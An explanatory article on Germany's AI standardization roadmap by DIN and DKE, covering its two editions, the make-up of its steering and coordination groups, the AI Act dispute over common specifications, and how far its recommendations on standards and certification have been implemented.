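# The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence: its steering group, two editions and results

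## What is the roadmap, and why did Germany commission it?

The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence sets out which technical standards for AI exist, which are missing and who should write the missing ones. Two German standards bodies, DIN and DKE, drew it up for the federal economics ministry with the help of several hundred outside experts. The first edition appeared in November 2020 and a rewritten second edition in December 2022. DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, is a private non-profit association. It acts as the country's standards body in European and international work under a contract with the federal government, as Sehnert explained in *Artificial Intelligence at DIN e.V* (2018). DKE, the German Commission for Electrical, Electronic and Information Technologies of DIN and VDE, does the same work for electrical and electronic technology.

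The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (DIN and DKE, 2022) aims to list the existing standards that bear on AI and to identify gaps, which DIN and DKE call standardization needs, with recommendations for filling them. The recommendations are mainly for industry, but also for testing and certification bodies, politicians, researchers and civil society. None of these groups has to act on them, and the gaps remain until someone writes the missing standards.

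A standard is a technical rule that interested parties adopt by consensus after a period of public comment. A specification, in Germany often a "DIN SPEC", is produced faster by a smaller group. Companies use both voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives machine translation as an example of what a standard could do for AI. Engineers commonly rate translation systems with a score called BLEU, which compares the machine's text with human translations on a scale up to 100. A score of 15 was very bad, and the best systems of 2020 reached just over 45. But BLEU does not measure how serious an error is, so a misplaced "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence may barely affect the score. A standard could set a better measure and a minimum quality for each use. If a system fell below the minimum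 for witness statements, a court would have to hire a sworn human translator.

The roadmap also refers throughout to conformity assessment and certification. Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, and manufacturers can often carry it out themselves. Certification is a stricter form in which an independent third party confirms the result in writing.

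### How a listed need can become a rule

A committee first has to take up the need. In Germany this is usually DIN's committee on artificial intelligence, which "mirrors" the international committees in the field. According to slides from DIN (2019), the mirror committee sends experts and delegates to international meetings, and experts who do not travel can put their position forward through it. The committees it mirrors include SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards, and JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021 to draft AI standards, and experts apply to join through their national standards body. German companies and researchers therefore apply through DIN or DKE. CEN-CENELEC noted when the second edition came out that the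 roadmap was meant to feed the German list into these European and international bodies.

Most standards that emerge from such committees have no special legal standing. A harmonised European standard does, and DIN and DKE describe how one comes about:

1. The European Commission drafts a request for standards that would support a particular EU law, and consults standards bodies and other interested parties on it.
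2. The member states vote on the request in a committee.
3. The European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications institute ETSI) accept the request and write the standard. A consultant whom the Commission pays checks whether the text fits the request and the law.
4. The Commission decides whether to list the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only this listing makes it a harmonised standard.

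Even after that, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally if it thinks the standard falls short of the law.

Listing a standard creates a presumption of conformity. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, if a high-risk AI system conforms to a listed standard, authorities presume that it meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it has to show compliance another way, which DIN and DKE expected to involve more technical documentation.

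A current draft on AI risk management shows how this route works and how long it takes. DIN (2026) published the German and English text as draft DIN EN 18228 on 11 September 2026 and opened it to public comment for two months. A DIN working committee is responsible for it in Germany and a JTC 21 working group in Europe. Risk management was the first of ten subjects in the Commission's draft request of May 2022. The public draft appeared more than four years after that request, and adoption and listing were still to come.

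### The government's commission and its motives

The idea of a roadmap came from the government. In November 2018 the research, economics and labour ministries presented the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), a programme worth around €3 billion up to 2025. One of its twelve fields of action is "Setting standards", and that chapter begins with the sentence "Those who set the standards determine the market." The government promised there to develop a roadmap with DIN that would also require a review of whether existing standards are compatible with AI. It wanted agreed terms and classifications for AI, and better representation of European interests in international committees.

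The government called writing the standards primarily a task for the private sector and urged businesses to take a more active part. It also said it would look into paying for experts from small firms and start-ups to attend international meetings, since these firms' interests could otherwise be overlooked.

DIN repeated the commercial argument almost word for word. When it announced the project in May 2019, its chairman, Christoph Winterhalter, said that "whoever wants to shape the market must define the standards", and that others would do so if Germany did not (DIN, 2019). The ministry and the two standards bodies opened the work in Berlin on 16 October 2019 before about 300 people. DIN and DKE's *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019) presented the event as a building block of the federal strategy.

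The most frequently recurring motive is exports. In the first edition, DIN and DKE say Germany has excellent AI research but is much less successful than China or the United States at turning it into products. Standards were supposed to speed up that transfer and open foreign markets, especially to small and medium-sized firms. The government hoped to turn the slogan "AI – Made in Germany" into a recognised mark of quality. At the launch, DIN's press release *AI – Made in Germany* (2020) quoted Wolfgang Wahlster, who chaired the first edition's steering group, as saying that research results could become "export hits".

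The second concern was international influence. DIN and DKE name China and the United States as major drivers of international AI standards, and warn that those standards will reflect European values only if Europeans sit on the committees. The first edition also notes that some Germans reject AI on ethical grounds, and presents standards for quality, fairness and robustness partly as a way to gain their acceptance.

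The roadmap offers little evidence for its economic case. Both editions say standards benefit Germany by about €17 billion a year, but that figure covers standards of every kind and is weak evidence about AI. The first edition also suggests that products built on European values will find more acceptance worldwide than American or Chinese ones, but its introduction offers no data to support this.

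### Two editions

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning ministry | Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy (BMWi) | The same ministry, by then Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK) |
| Start | 16 October 2019 | 20 January 2022 |
| Publication | November 2020 | December 2022 |
| Experts | About 300 (later given as "more than 300") | More than 570 |
| Handover | To the federal government at its Digital Summit, 30 November 2020 | To economics minister Robert Habeck at the Digital Summit, 9 December 2022 |
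| Main topics | Seven | Nine |
| Length | About 200 pages | More than 400 pages |

The handover dates come from two DIN pages, *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* and *Standardization Roadmap AI*. The second edition can be read without the first. It adds chapters on financial services, on energy and the environment, and on "sociotechnical systems", meaning the people and workplaces around an AI system. Ethics is now part of the chapter on basic topics instead of having its own.

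The larger change came in April 2021, five months after the first edition, when the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and placed almost no obligations on most systems. Makers of high-risk systems, such as systems with safety functions or a role in critical infrastructure, would have to meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission stated these requirements in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards.

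This gave the roadmap a legal purpose it had lacked in 2020. One task of the second edition was to identify the standards the Act would need, and DIN and DKE offered the result as groundwork for the ten subjects in the Commission's draft request. As they read the draft Act, manufacturers of certain high-risk systems could assess their own products if they fully applied harmonised standards. Without such standards, they would need a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. It would inspect their quality management and documentation, with full access to training and test data and, if necessary, the source code.

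DIN and DKE expected the Act to pass in 2022 or 2023 and to apply two years later. They asked for generous transition periods because reaching consensus takes time. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

DIN and DKE called the roadmap a "living document" and promised regular updates, but neither appears to have announced a third edition as of early December 2026. In April 2026 DKE was still presenting the second edition on its website. The federal government has since published a broader AI plan, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It promises to identify and support strategic standards work if the budget allows, but that measure does not mention a new edition.

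### The dispute over common specifications

DIN and DKE welcomed the draft Act in general but objected to Article 41, which would allow the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, instead of waiting for the standards bodies. DIN and DKE feared a parallel system whose requirements would compete with those in European standards. They also argued that the Commission's procedure would be less inclusive and less transparent than theirs, and that good technical rules depend on expertise from industry. They concluded that common specifications should be only a last resort.

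The standards bodies' objection may be right, but they have an interest in the question. They organise the committees that common specifications would bypass, and DIN sells the documents those committees produce. It lists the draft on AI risk management at €173.40 and up.

The argument for letting the Commission write its own rules is that a law which relies on standards runs into trouble when they do not arrive. Recital 121 of the adopted Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, therefore lets the Commission act where the Official Journal lists no relevant standards. As a concession to the standards bodies, under the recital the Commission should first take into account whether a standard is late because its subject is technically complex.

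The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 41*, keeps the power but attaches conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and then one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no European standards body accepted the request;
- the standards missed the deadline;
- they do too little to address concerns about fundamental rights;
- they do not comply with the request.

A further condition is that the Official Journal lists no harmonised standard for the requirement and the Commission does not expect to list one within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum while drafting the rules and adopt them through a procedure that involves the member states.

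Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are harder to ignore, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. But once a harmonised standard covering the same requirements is listed, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specification, which largely addresses the fear that common specifications would become a permanent parallel system.

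The deadline condition could apply in practice. In the 2025 annual report of its information technology committee, DIN acknowledged that major difficulties in reaching consensus on the AI Act standards made the Commission's deadline impossible to meet. Whether the Commission could now intervene depends on how long it considers it reasonable to wait, and drafts such as the one on risk management give it a reason to wait.

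The claim that standards bodies are the more transparent option has also become harder to defend. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness about how AI standards are made. Her request to the Commission, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), concerned the organisations that develop the standards. It does not show that the Commission would be more open if it wrote the rules itself.

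In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation that would repeal the 2012 regulation, as Adach reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) for the technology policy group OpenForum Europe. The Commission argues that the present system can struggle to keep pace with innovation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and clarify when it may use common specifications. The proposal would also let other standards developers contribute, which would weaken the privileged position that DIN and DKE held when they made their objection.

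## Who steered the roadmap, and who wrote it?

DIN and DKE managed and published the roadmap, but they shared control of its content with outsiders. A Steering Group of senior people from government, industry and research directed the first edition. In May 2021 three ministries set up the Coordination Group AI Standardization and Conformity, which replaced the Steering Group and directed the second edition. Working groups of volunteers wrote both editions.

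### The Steering Group

The economics ministry, DIN and leading figures from industry, research and politics founded the Steering Group on 1 August 2019. DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019) names 18 members. Companies held four seats (IBM, Bosch, Siemens and the start-up neurocat). Trade associations held another four, among them the chambers of commerce and eco, which represents internet companies. Four members came from research. The economics and labour ministries had one seat each, and another went to Andreas Steier, a Christian Democratic member of the Bundestag and its study commission on AI. DIN and the association of the TÜV companies, whose business is testing and certifying products, also had one seat each. Civil society had one seat, held by Stefan Heumann of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. No trade union or consumer organisation took part.

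Wolfgang Wahlster headed the steering group. Vicomtech, a research centre he advises, says in its profile *Wolfgang Wahlster* that he was a founding director of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and its CEO for many years. By 2019 he was DFKI's Chief Executive Advisor, and he represented the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a national AI forum for researchers, companies and politicians, in the group. When work began that October, he promised a list of gaps ranked by urgency, especially on quality, traceability, explainability and reliability (DIN, 2019).

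By the time the first edition appeared, the group had 20 members. DIN's *Steering group for the Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows how the membership had changed. Microsoft's German subsidiary, the digital industry association Bitkom and the research ministry had gained seats, and IBM had replaced Matthias Hartmann with Wolfgang Hildesheim. Oliver Grün, who represented an association of medium-sized IT firms, had left. His departure fit a little awkwardly with the government's aim of making the project useful to smaller firms, although neurocat kept its seat. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Plattform Lernende Systeme each sent a permanent guest.

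### The Coordination Group

The Steering Group was to structure the roadmap and set its direction, while the Coordination Group had a broader job. The Coordination Group first met in May 2021 at the invitation of the economics, labour and research ministries (eco, *Inaugural Meeting of the German AI Standardisation and Conformity Coordination Group*, 2021). According to the mandate given in *Die Weichen stellen für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Elmas, 2021), the government commissioned the group to carry out all activities necessary to implement the roadmap. Its tasks included helping to shape the EU's rules on AI, checking whether existing standards were suitable for AI, preparing the second edition, and advising on innovation policy more generally.

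Sources disagree about the size of the group. eco called it a 21-member committee. Elmas, speaking later the same month, showed 18 seats, one of them vacant, and a permanent guest. In the second edition, DIN and DKE give the number as 17, but their chart of members reaches that total only by including Johannes Winter of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a permanent guest. The group therefore had 16 members, which matches DIN's membership page. The table compares its make-up with that of the Steering Group.

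| Interest | Steering Group, August 2019 | Steering Group, November 2020 | Coordination Group, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries and parliament | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Research | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Individual companies | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Trade associations and chambers | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Testing companies' association | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unions and civil society | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Standards bodies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
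| Total | 18 | 20 | 16 |

Individual companies no longer had seats of their own, but some of their employees still took part as delegates of a whole industry. Hildesheim of IBM represented Bitkom, Christoph Peylo of Bosch represented the associations of machine builders and carmakers, and Tobias Heimann of Siemens Healthineers represented the electrical industry.

Civil society's gain was also smaller than it first looked. In May 2021 the group had three members from "society and ethics": Detlef Gerst of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, Julia Kloiber of the digital policy non-profit Superrr Lab, and Jutta Gurkmann of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. By December 2022 Gurkmann had left, and no one from a consumer organisation had replaced her. The labour ministry's representative, Julia Borggräfe, had also left, although her ministry was one of the three founders. DIN's membership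 page does not explain either departure.

Wahlster stayed on in the new group as a member for the Plattform Lernende Systeme, but no available source identifies him as the group's chair. Elmas and DIN both list him among the research members and mark nobody as chair. He and DIN's chairman, Christoph Winterhalter, published both editions. Wahlster signed the first foreword as "Head of the Steering Group" and the second only as DFKI's adviser.

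Some confusion on this point is understandable because the second foreword thanks the working groups "on behalf of the steering group", which had ceased to exist a year and a half earlier. At a conference in Lübeck a month after the change, Wahlster (2021) still used the title of Steering Group chairman in *The German AI Standardization Roadmap*.

### How the groups divided the work

The Coordination Group set the direction of the second edition and was responsible for its content. One level down, an Expert Group of 24 people supported the Coordination Group's members and kept in touch with related initiatives. At the third level, nine working groups wrote the chapters, and their heads reported to both the Coordination Group and the Expert Group. The organisation chart in DIN and DKE's *Normungsroadmap KI*, the German version of the second edition, also shows the heads consulting one another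 across groups. Filiz Elmas, who leads DIN's business development on AI, coordinated the project in both editions.

Elmas had described the middle level in 2021 as a group of "sherpas", staff the Coordination Group's members would send to do the detailed work. The Expert Group largely followed that plan. Seven of its members came from trade associations and chambers, and six from ministries and federal agencies. IG Metall sent Jürgen Klippert. Superrr Lab and the consumer organisations had no representatives in the group.

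The Coordination Group and the heads of the working groups met privately and adopted the final recommendations by consensus. The Steering Group had done the same for the first edition, after six meetings in 2020. The working group heads therefore helped approve recommendations from their own groups. Three of them (Daniel Loevenich of the BSI, Maximilian Poretschkin of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and Rosmarie Steininger of the company Chemistree) also sat in the Expert Group, to which they reported. The people approving the text therefore understood it, but the overlap also made the upper levels a weaker check on the authors.

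### The working groups

The first edition took seven months and more than 60 meetings to write, according to Elmas. DIN and DKE credit 185 authors and 88 other participants. In early 2021, DIN held six workshops to discuss and rank the gaps the authors had found, and about 500 people registered. The working groups for the second edition met entirely online. Anyone from industry, research, the public sector or civil society could offer to join.

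| Topic | Heads, first edition | Heads, second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Basic topics | Peter Deussen (Microsoft), Wolfgang Hildesheim (IBM) | Peter Deussen (Microsoft), Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug (neurocat) |
| Ethics / responsible AI | Tobias Krafft (Technical University Kaiserslautern) | No separate group |
| Testing and certification (first edition: quality, conformity assessment and certification) | Maximilian Poretschkin (Fraunhofer IAIS), Daniel Loevenich (BSI) | The same |
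| Security and safety (first edition: IT security) | Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug (secunet) | Rasmus Adler (Fraunhofer IESE), Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug (neurocat) |
| Industrial automation | Christoph Legat (HEKUMA) | The same |
| Mobility (first edition: mobility and logistics) | Reinhard Stolle, Bogdan Bereczki (both Argo AI) | Simon Burton (Fraunhofer IKS), Christian Müller (DFKI) |
| Medicine | Johann Wilhelm Weidringer (Bavarian State Chamber of Physicians and German Medical Association) | Jackie Ma (Fraunhofer HHI), Dirk Schlesinger (TÜV AI Lab) |
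| Sociotechnical systems | – | Rosmarie Steininger (Chemistree), Patricia Stock (REFA-Institut), Lajla Fetic (Bertelsmann Stiftung) |
| Financial services | – | Oliver Maspfuhl (Deutsche Bank) |
| Energy and environment | – | Mathias Uslar (OFFIS), Maximilian Schildt (RWTH Aachen University) |

More of the second edition's 16 heads worked for universities or research institutes (seven) than for ordinary companies (five). Leadership on mobility passed from two employees of Argo AI, a self-driving car company, to two researchers.

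But responsibility for ethics passed from a university researcher to the heads of basic topics, who worked for Microsoft and neurocat, when the subject lost its own chapter. The new group on sociotechnical systems partly offset this, as one of its three heads came from a charitable foundation. In medicine, heads from a research institute and a testing company replaced the representative of the doctors' chambers.

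DIN and DKE also published a breakdown of everyone in the second edition's working groups. Two of its eight categories are companies, one for those with at least 500 employees and one for those with fewer. The two largest shares of any categories are 30% and 19%, so companies made up at most 49% of participants. In the first edition, which also split companies by size, the equivalent maximum was 45%. These figures exclude trade associations, which were counted separately, so business as a whole may have had a majority. Headcounts are a poor guide to influence in groups that work by consensus, where a few people with time to draft and attend every meeting can matter more than a larger number who rarely speak.

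### Should standards bodies decide questions of rights?

Critics of AI standardization object that technical committees, where industry has the most influence, end up deciding questions about people's rights. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection to the draft AI Act in 2021, arguing that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making.

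In one of the first edition's five main recommendations, DIN and DKE proposed a standardised "initial criticality check" for AI systems that make decisions about people, their belongings or their access to scarce resources. The check would quickly establish whether a system could endanger fundamental rights or democratic values. Systems that could not would be exempt from transparency and traceability requirements. Harmless applications would then need much less paperwork. But whoever sets the threshold is making a political choice as much as a technical one, because it influences which people can find out how a machine reached a decision about them.

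In the first edition, DIN and DKE say that society and politics must define what is ethical, and that standards can then help put those values into practice. This distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain in practice, as the criticality check shows. A law may require systems that threaten fundamental rights to be transparent without specifying how much of a threat is enough.

Their other answer is about procedure. DIN's 1975 contract with the federal government obliges it to ensure fair procedures that let less powerful parties take part (Gabler 2019, *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene*). The first edition promises small firms that "it is not the larger party that decides, but the consensus". The second calls standardization a joint task that depends on broad participation. IG Metall and Superrr Lab had seats in the body that approved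 the second edition, and in principle either could have refused to join the consensus.

Participation was open, but the experts were volunteers, and a large company can let an employee spend months on a working group far more easily than a small charity can. There were also only two union and civil society members, compared with seven from trade associations, chambers and the testing companies' association. The forewords report that the groups reached consensus but not what anyone conceded, so they don't show how much influence those two members had.

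Businesses also had different interests, since manufacturers would have to pay for certification that the TÜV companies would sell. In his Lübeck talk, Wahlster presented the TÜV association's own survey of 1,000 managers as evidence of high demand for testing and certifying AI. He also warned in the talk that regulation must not hamper European AI companies in what he called an unfair hurdle race against the giants of the United States and China.

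In the second foreword, which has a similar emphasis, Wahlster and Winterhalter write that standardization can "objectify the often critical public debate on AI risks", so that companies invest more. They treat the debate mainly as an obstacle to investment, but it is also where people without a seat on a committee can object, even if some of it may well have been ill-informed.

Consumers had other ways to take part in standards work. DIN's Consumer Council represents them, and in June 2023 it was looking for people to join a circle of AI experts (DIN-Verbraucherrat, 2023). A year later Civic Coding (2024), a network for AI in the public interest, published a guide to quick and easy ways to join German and European standards work. Both efforts came after the second edition was finished.

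## What has come of the recommendations?

DIN has published its own tally of progress on the recommendations in both editions. As of the latest update, in December 2024, work on most of the needs that the second edition addressed to standards bodies was unfinished. DIN and DKE also called for a national programme to test and certify AI, but only parts of it exist, and the standards for the AI Act are late. It is often hard to tell whether the roadmap contributed much to the standards that have appeared.

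### DIN's own count

DIN began implementing the second edition with a public event on 26 January 2023, for which more than 900 people registered. Under DIN's *Implementation of Results (Roadmap 2nd edition)* (2023), the relevant standards committees were to take up the standardization needs, and DIN asked for more experts to help them. In slides from that May, DIN (2023) listed an ad hoc group for the roadmap's recommendations.

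The figures come from two DIN brochures published in 2024. *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* covers the first edition as of 5 February 2024. *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* covers the second as of 4 December 2024 and appears to be the latest count.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
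| Needs addressed to standardization | 46 | 88 |
| Needs addressed to research | 10 | 14 |
| Needs addressed to lawmakers | 11 | 9 |
| Notes | 11 | 5 |
| Overarching recommendations | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 83 | 122 |
| People recruited into standards work | 181 | 346 |
| Of these, in standards committees | 40 | 85 |

In both brochures, DIN describes the overarching recommendations, which are the main ones in each edition, as additional to the 83 items in the first edition and the 122 in the second, but the categories add up to those totals only if the overarching recommendations are included. The first edition therefore has 78 needs and five overarching recommendations, and the second has 116 needs and six.

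By February 2024, DIN had completed at most 19 (41%) of the first edition's 46 standardization needs. By December 2024, it had completed at most 31 (35%) of the second edition's 88. These limits are the largest shares that DIN's charts give for any status, so the real completion rates may be much lower.

A need could also come off the first edition's list unmet, because one status was "covered in the second edition". In 2024, DIN added the statuses "partly implemented" and "will not be implemented" for the second edition. By December, it had decided against at least two of the standardization needs.

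DIN also moved needs between categories. Its April 2024 version of the second brochure has 85 needs for standardization and 18 for research, while its July version has 89 and 14, with the total unchanged at 122. Small changes in the shares over that year could therefore come from re-sorting, so they are poor evidence of progress.

DIN gives no completion figures for the needs addressed to lawmakers. The measures it lists are a position paper and talks with German and European politicians. These are forms of lobbying, and they don't show whether any lawmaker followed the recommendations.

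DIN also interprets "measure" loosely for the overarching recommendations. For two of the first edition's five, on data reference models and a basic security standard for AI, it names only the committee responsible. The second edition's recommendation to treat people as part of an AI system had progressed only to a discussion in an ergonomics committee by December 2024.

In the first edition, DIN and DKE called for an "initial criticality check", a quick test that would exempt harmless systems from transparency requirements. DIN names ISO/IEC 42005 as the corresponding measure. This international standard gives organisations useful guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society, but it doesn't set a threshold below which a system is exempt. In Europe, the AI Act now makes most of these distinctions through its own list of high-risk uses.

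### New experts and committees

One aim of the roadmap was to bring more AI experts into standards work and strengthen Germany's presence on international committees. DIN's count of people recruited under the second edition rose from 247 in April 2024 to 346 in December. This number may include some of the 181 people recruited under the first edition, so adding the two figures could count some people twice.

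Only about a quarter of the 346 joined standards committees. The other 261 joined ad hoc groups, groups that write DIN SPECs, or "user circles", where companies and researchers discuss subjects such as foundation models or how to put the AI Act into practice. Some of this work may feed into standards later, but members of user circles have no part in approving them.

The figures also leave out how long people stayed and what they contributed. They cannot show how many would have joined anyway, which is a serious problem because the AI Act gave companies a strong reason to take part. For comparison, DIN's whole information technology committee had more than 900 experts and officers in 2025.

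The AI committee's own work shows better signs of activity. According to DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2025), the committee set up four working groups in 2024 because it had so many projects and its experts had such different interests. They deal with basic standards and conformity, data, trustworthiness, and applications. In 2025 the groups met 35 times between them, and the full committee met eight times. DIN also lists new committees for AI in medicine and in non-destructive testing (checking a part for flaws without damaging it).

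German influence abroad is more mixed. A German, Sebastian Hallensleben, chaired JTC 21 in 2023. But none of the international and European secretariats that DIN's information technology committee ran in 2025 belonged to JTC 21 or SC 42. A secretariat organises a committee's work and costs money to run. That year a funding gap led the information technology committee to consider giving up the secretariat of the European committee on cybersecurity, until it obtained more funds.

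### Is there a certification programme?

Both editions recommended a national effort on testing and certifying AI, and the second called for a "horizontal" programme, one that works across industries. *Evaluation Standards for Conformity Assessment of Trustworthy Cloud-based AI Applications* (Loevenich, 2022) describes most clearly what this could look like. Loevenich and Maximilian Poretschkin headed the roadmap's testing and certification group.

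In his plan, an assessor would start with a whole product, such as a car, and work out what could go wrong with it. The assessor would turn those risks into requirements for each AI component, test the components against criteria that are the same for every industry, and combine the results into a judgement on the car. The assessor could be the manufacturer itself or a third party that issues a certificate. Suppliers could pass their test results along the supply chain, so that a carmaker would not have to repeat every test.

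The last step is the difficult one, because components that pass their own tests can still fail together. For example, a camera system's rare errors might happen in the conditions where the braking system relies on it most. Loevenich listed the ability to combine results as something the framework would need, but he didn't explain in the slides how to achieve it. His schedule ran from 2022 to 2025 and ended with transferring the results into an international or harmonised European standard.

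In spring 2025 there was still no uniform set of criteria for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. That August, usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) reported that the BSI had published two catalogues, one for federal agencies and one for the financial sector. Neither is the single set of criteria for all industries that the plan described.

The main project that DIN names for the first edition's recommendation is Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI"). Fraunhofer IAIS coordinates it with DIN and the universities of Bonn, Cologne and Aachen. The BSI and about 25 other organisations are associated partners. According to DIN's *Certified AI*, the project develops test criteria, methods and tools, tries them on real uses and passes suitable results to standards committees. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia pays for it, although the recommendation was for a national programme. The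 project began in March 2021 and was due to end in February 2026, but now runs until December 2026.

Fraunhofer IAIS has also published a detailed catalogue for assessing AI, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). It is intended for developers who want to build trustworthy systems and for auditors who examine them. Auditors can use such a catalogue, but a certification programme also needs organisations with the authority to issue certificates and rules on when they may do so.

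For the second edition's certification recommendation, DIN names ISO/IEC 42006 and a project called AICRIS. The brochure doesn't describe AICRIS or give any results from it, so the project is little evidence that the recommendation has been met. The table lists the documents that come closest to a certification programme.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Published in 2025 |
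| ISO/IEC 42007 | How to design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems | Project begun in November 2024 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment under the AI Act | Project begun in October 2024, listed as a planned document |
| DIN/TS 92004 | A risk scheme for the whole life of an AI system | Published by October 2024 |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning | Published in 2024 |
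| DIN SPEC 92006 | Requirements for AI test tools | At the business plan stage in December 2024 |
| MISSION KI quality standard | Voluntary checks for AI below the high-risk threshold | Presented in November 2025 |

ISO/IEC 42006 is the most important of the finished documents. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. These systems consist of the policies, responsibilities and checks through which a company controls its use of AI. A certificate is therefore evidence of how a company is run, but it doesn't show that a particular product is safe.

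The three German documents deal with parts of the testing itself. DIN/TS 92004 covers the risks that testers should look for. DIN SPEC 92005 covers how a system can estimate its own uncertainty, so that a doctor, for example, knows when to distrust its reading of a scan. DIN SPEC 92006 covers the software that testers use, because a faulty tool could lead them to approve a faulty system. An auditor might use all three, but none creates a certificate.

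Two projects could fill more of the gap. DIN's project page *Informationstechnologie* describes ISO/IEC 42007 as a framework and guidelines for developing conformity assessment schemes for AI. The European project, prEN 18285, is more closely tied to the AI Act. According to DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, it covers both assessment routes under the Act, internal control by the manufacturer and assessment with a notified body. Providers of systems that are not high-risk could use it voluntarily.

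Germany already has something close to a working scheme for those lower-risk systems. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced that the partners of MISSION KI, a national AI initiative, had presented a quality standard and an online testing portal. VDE, the engineering association that runs DKE with DIN, took part in the project. But the scheme leaves out high-risk systems, where a mistake would do the most harm. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can put these systems on the market.

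The kind of programme DIN and DKE recommended does not exist yet. A company can have its AI management certified, and it can check a low-risk system against a voluntary standard. But there is still no single tested procedure that works across industries and leads to a certificate for the AI system itself.

### The standards for the AI Act

The second edition was meant to prepare for the AI Act standards, but the result has been disappointing so far. The experts could not agree in time to meet the Commission's deadline.

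The 2025 report of DIN's information technology committee suggests that standards bodies were slower on AI than on other subjects. The committee was working on four Commission requests that year. The standards for the digital product passport, an electronic record of a product's materials and origin, were on course for 2026 despite controversial discussions. The first draft standards for the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products appeared in 2025. A new committee on data published its first drafts within months of its founding.

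DIN doesn't say what the experts disagreed about. One plausible explanation is that the people writing the AI standards have to turn general legal aims, such as protecting fundamental rights, into requirements that an engineer can check. The roadmap helped with only part of this problem by identifying which standards were missing. The people writing them still had to agree on how accurate or fair a system must be.

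EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI, came out in 2026. The draft on risk management, EN 18228, did not reach public comment until September of that year, and the conformity assessment framework is further behind. JTC 21 is working on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. According to DIN's *Informationstechnik*, that project began in September 2025 and the draft followed in November.

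A company that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed the standard in the Official Journal.

DIN and DKE asked for generous transition periods in 2022, and the EU has since given companies more time, partly because the standards bodies were late. Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

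The new dates are still tight. Public comment on the risk management draft closed in November 2026, about a year before the first high-risk duties apply. JTC 21 has to deal with the comments and adopt a final text, and the Commission has to decide whether to list it. Companies then need time to change their products and paperwork. If any of these steps takes as long as the earlier ones, many providers will have to show compliance without the standard.

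### Would the standards have come anyway?

DIN's brochures match each overarching recommendation with standards and projects. Several of these cannot have resulted from the roadmap, given their dates.

DIN lists VDE-AR-E 2842-61-2, a VDE application rule on trustworthy autonomous systems, as a measure for a recommendation from December 2022, but VDE published the rule in June 2021. DIN also lists the European technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894, on conformity assessment for AI, under two of the second edition's recommendations, but gives the report's starting date as 17 June 2022. Until July 2024 DIN even listed ISO 14040, a 2006 standard for assessing a product's environmental impact, but it had removed the standard by October.

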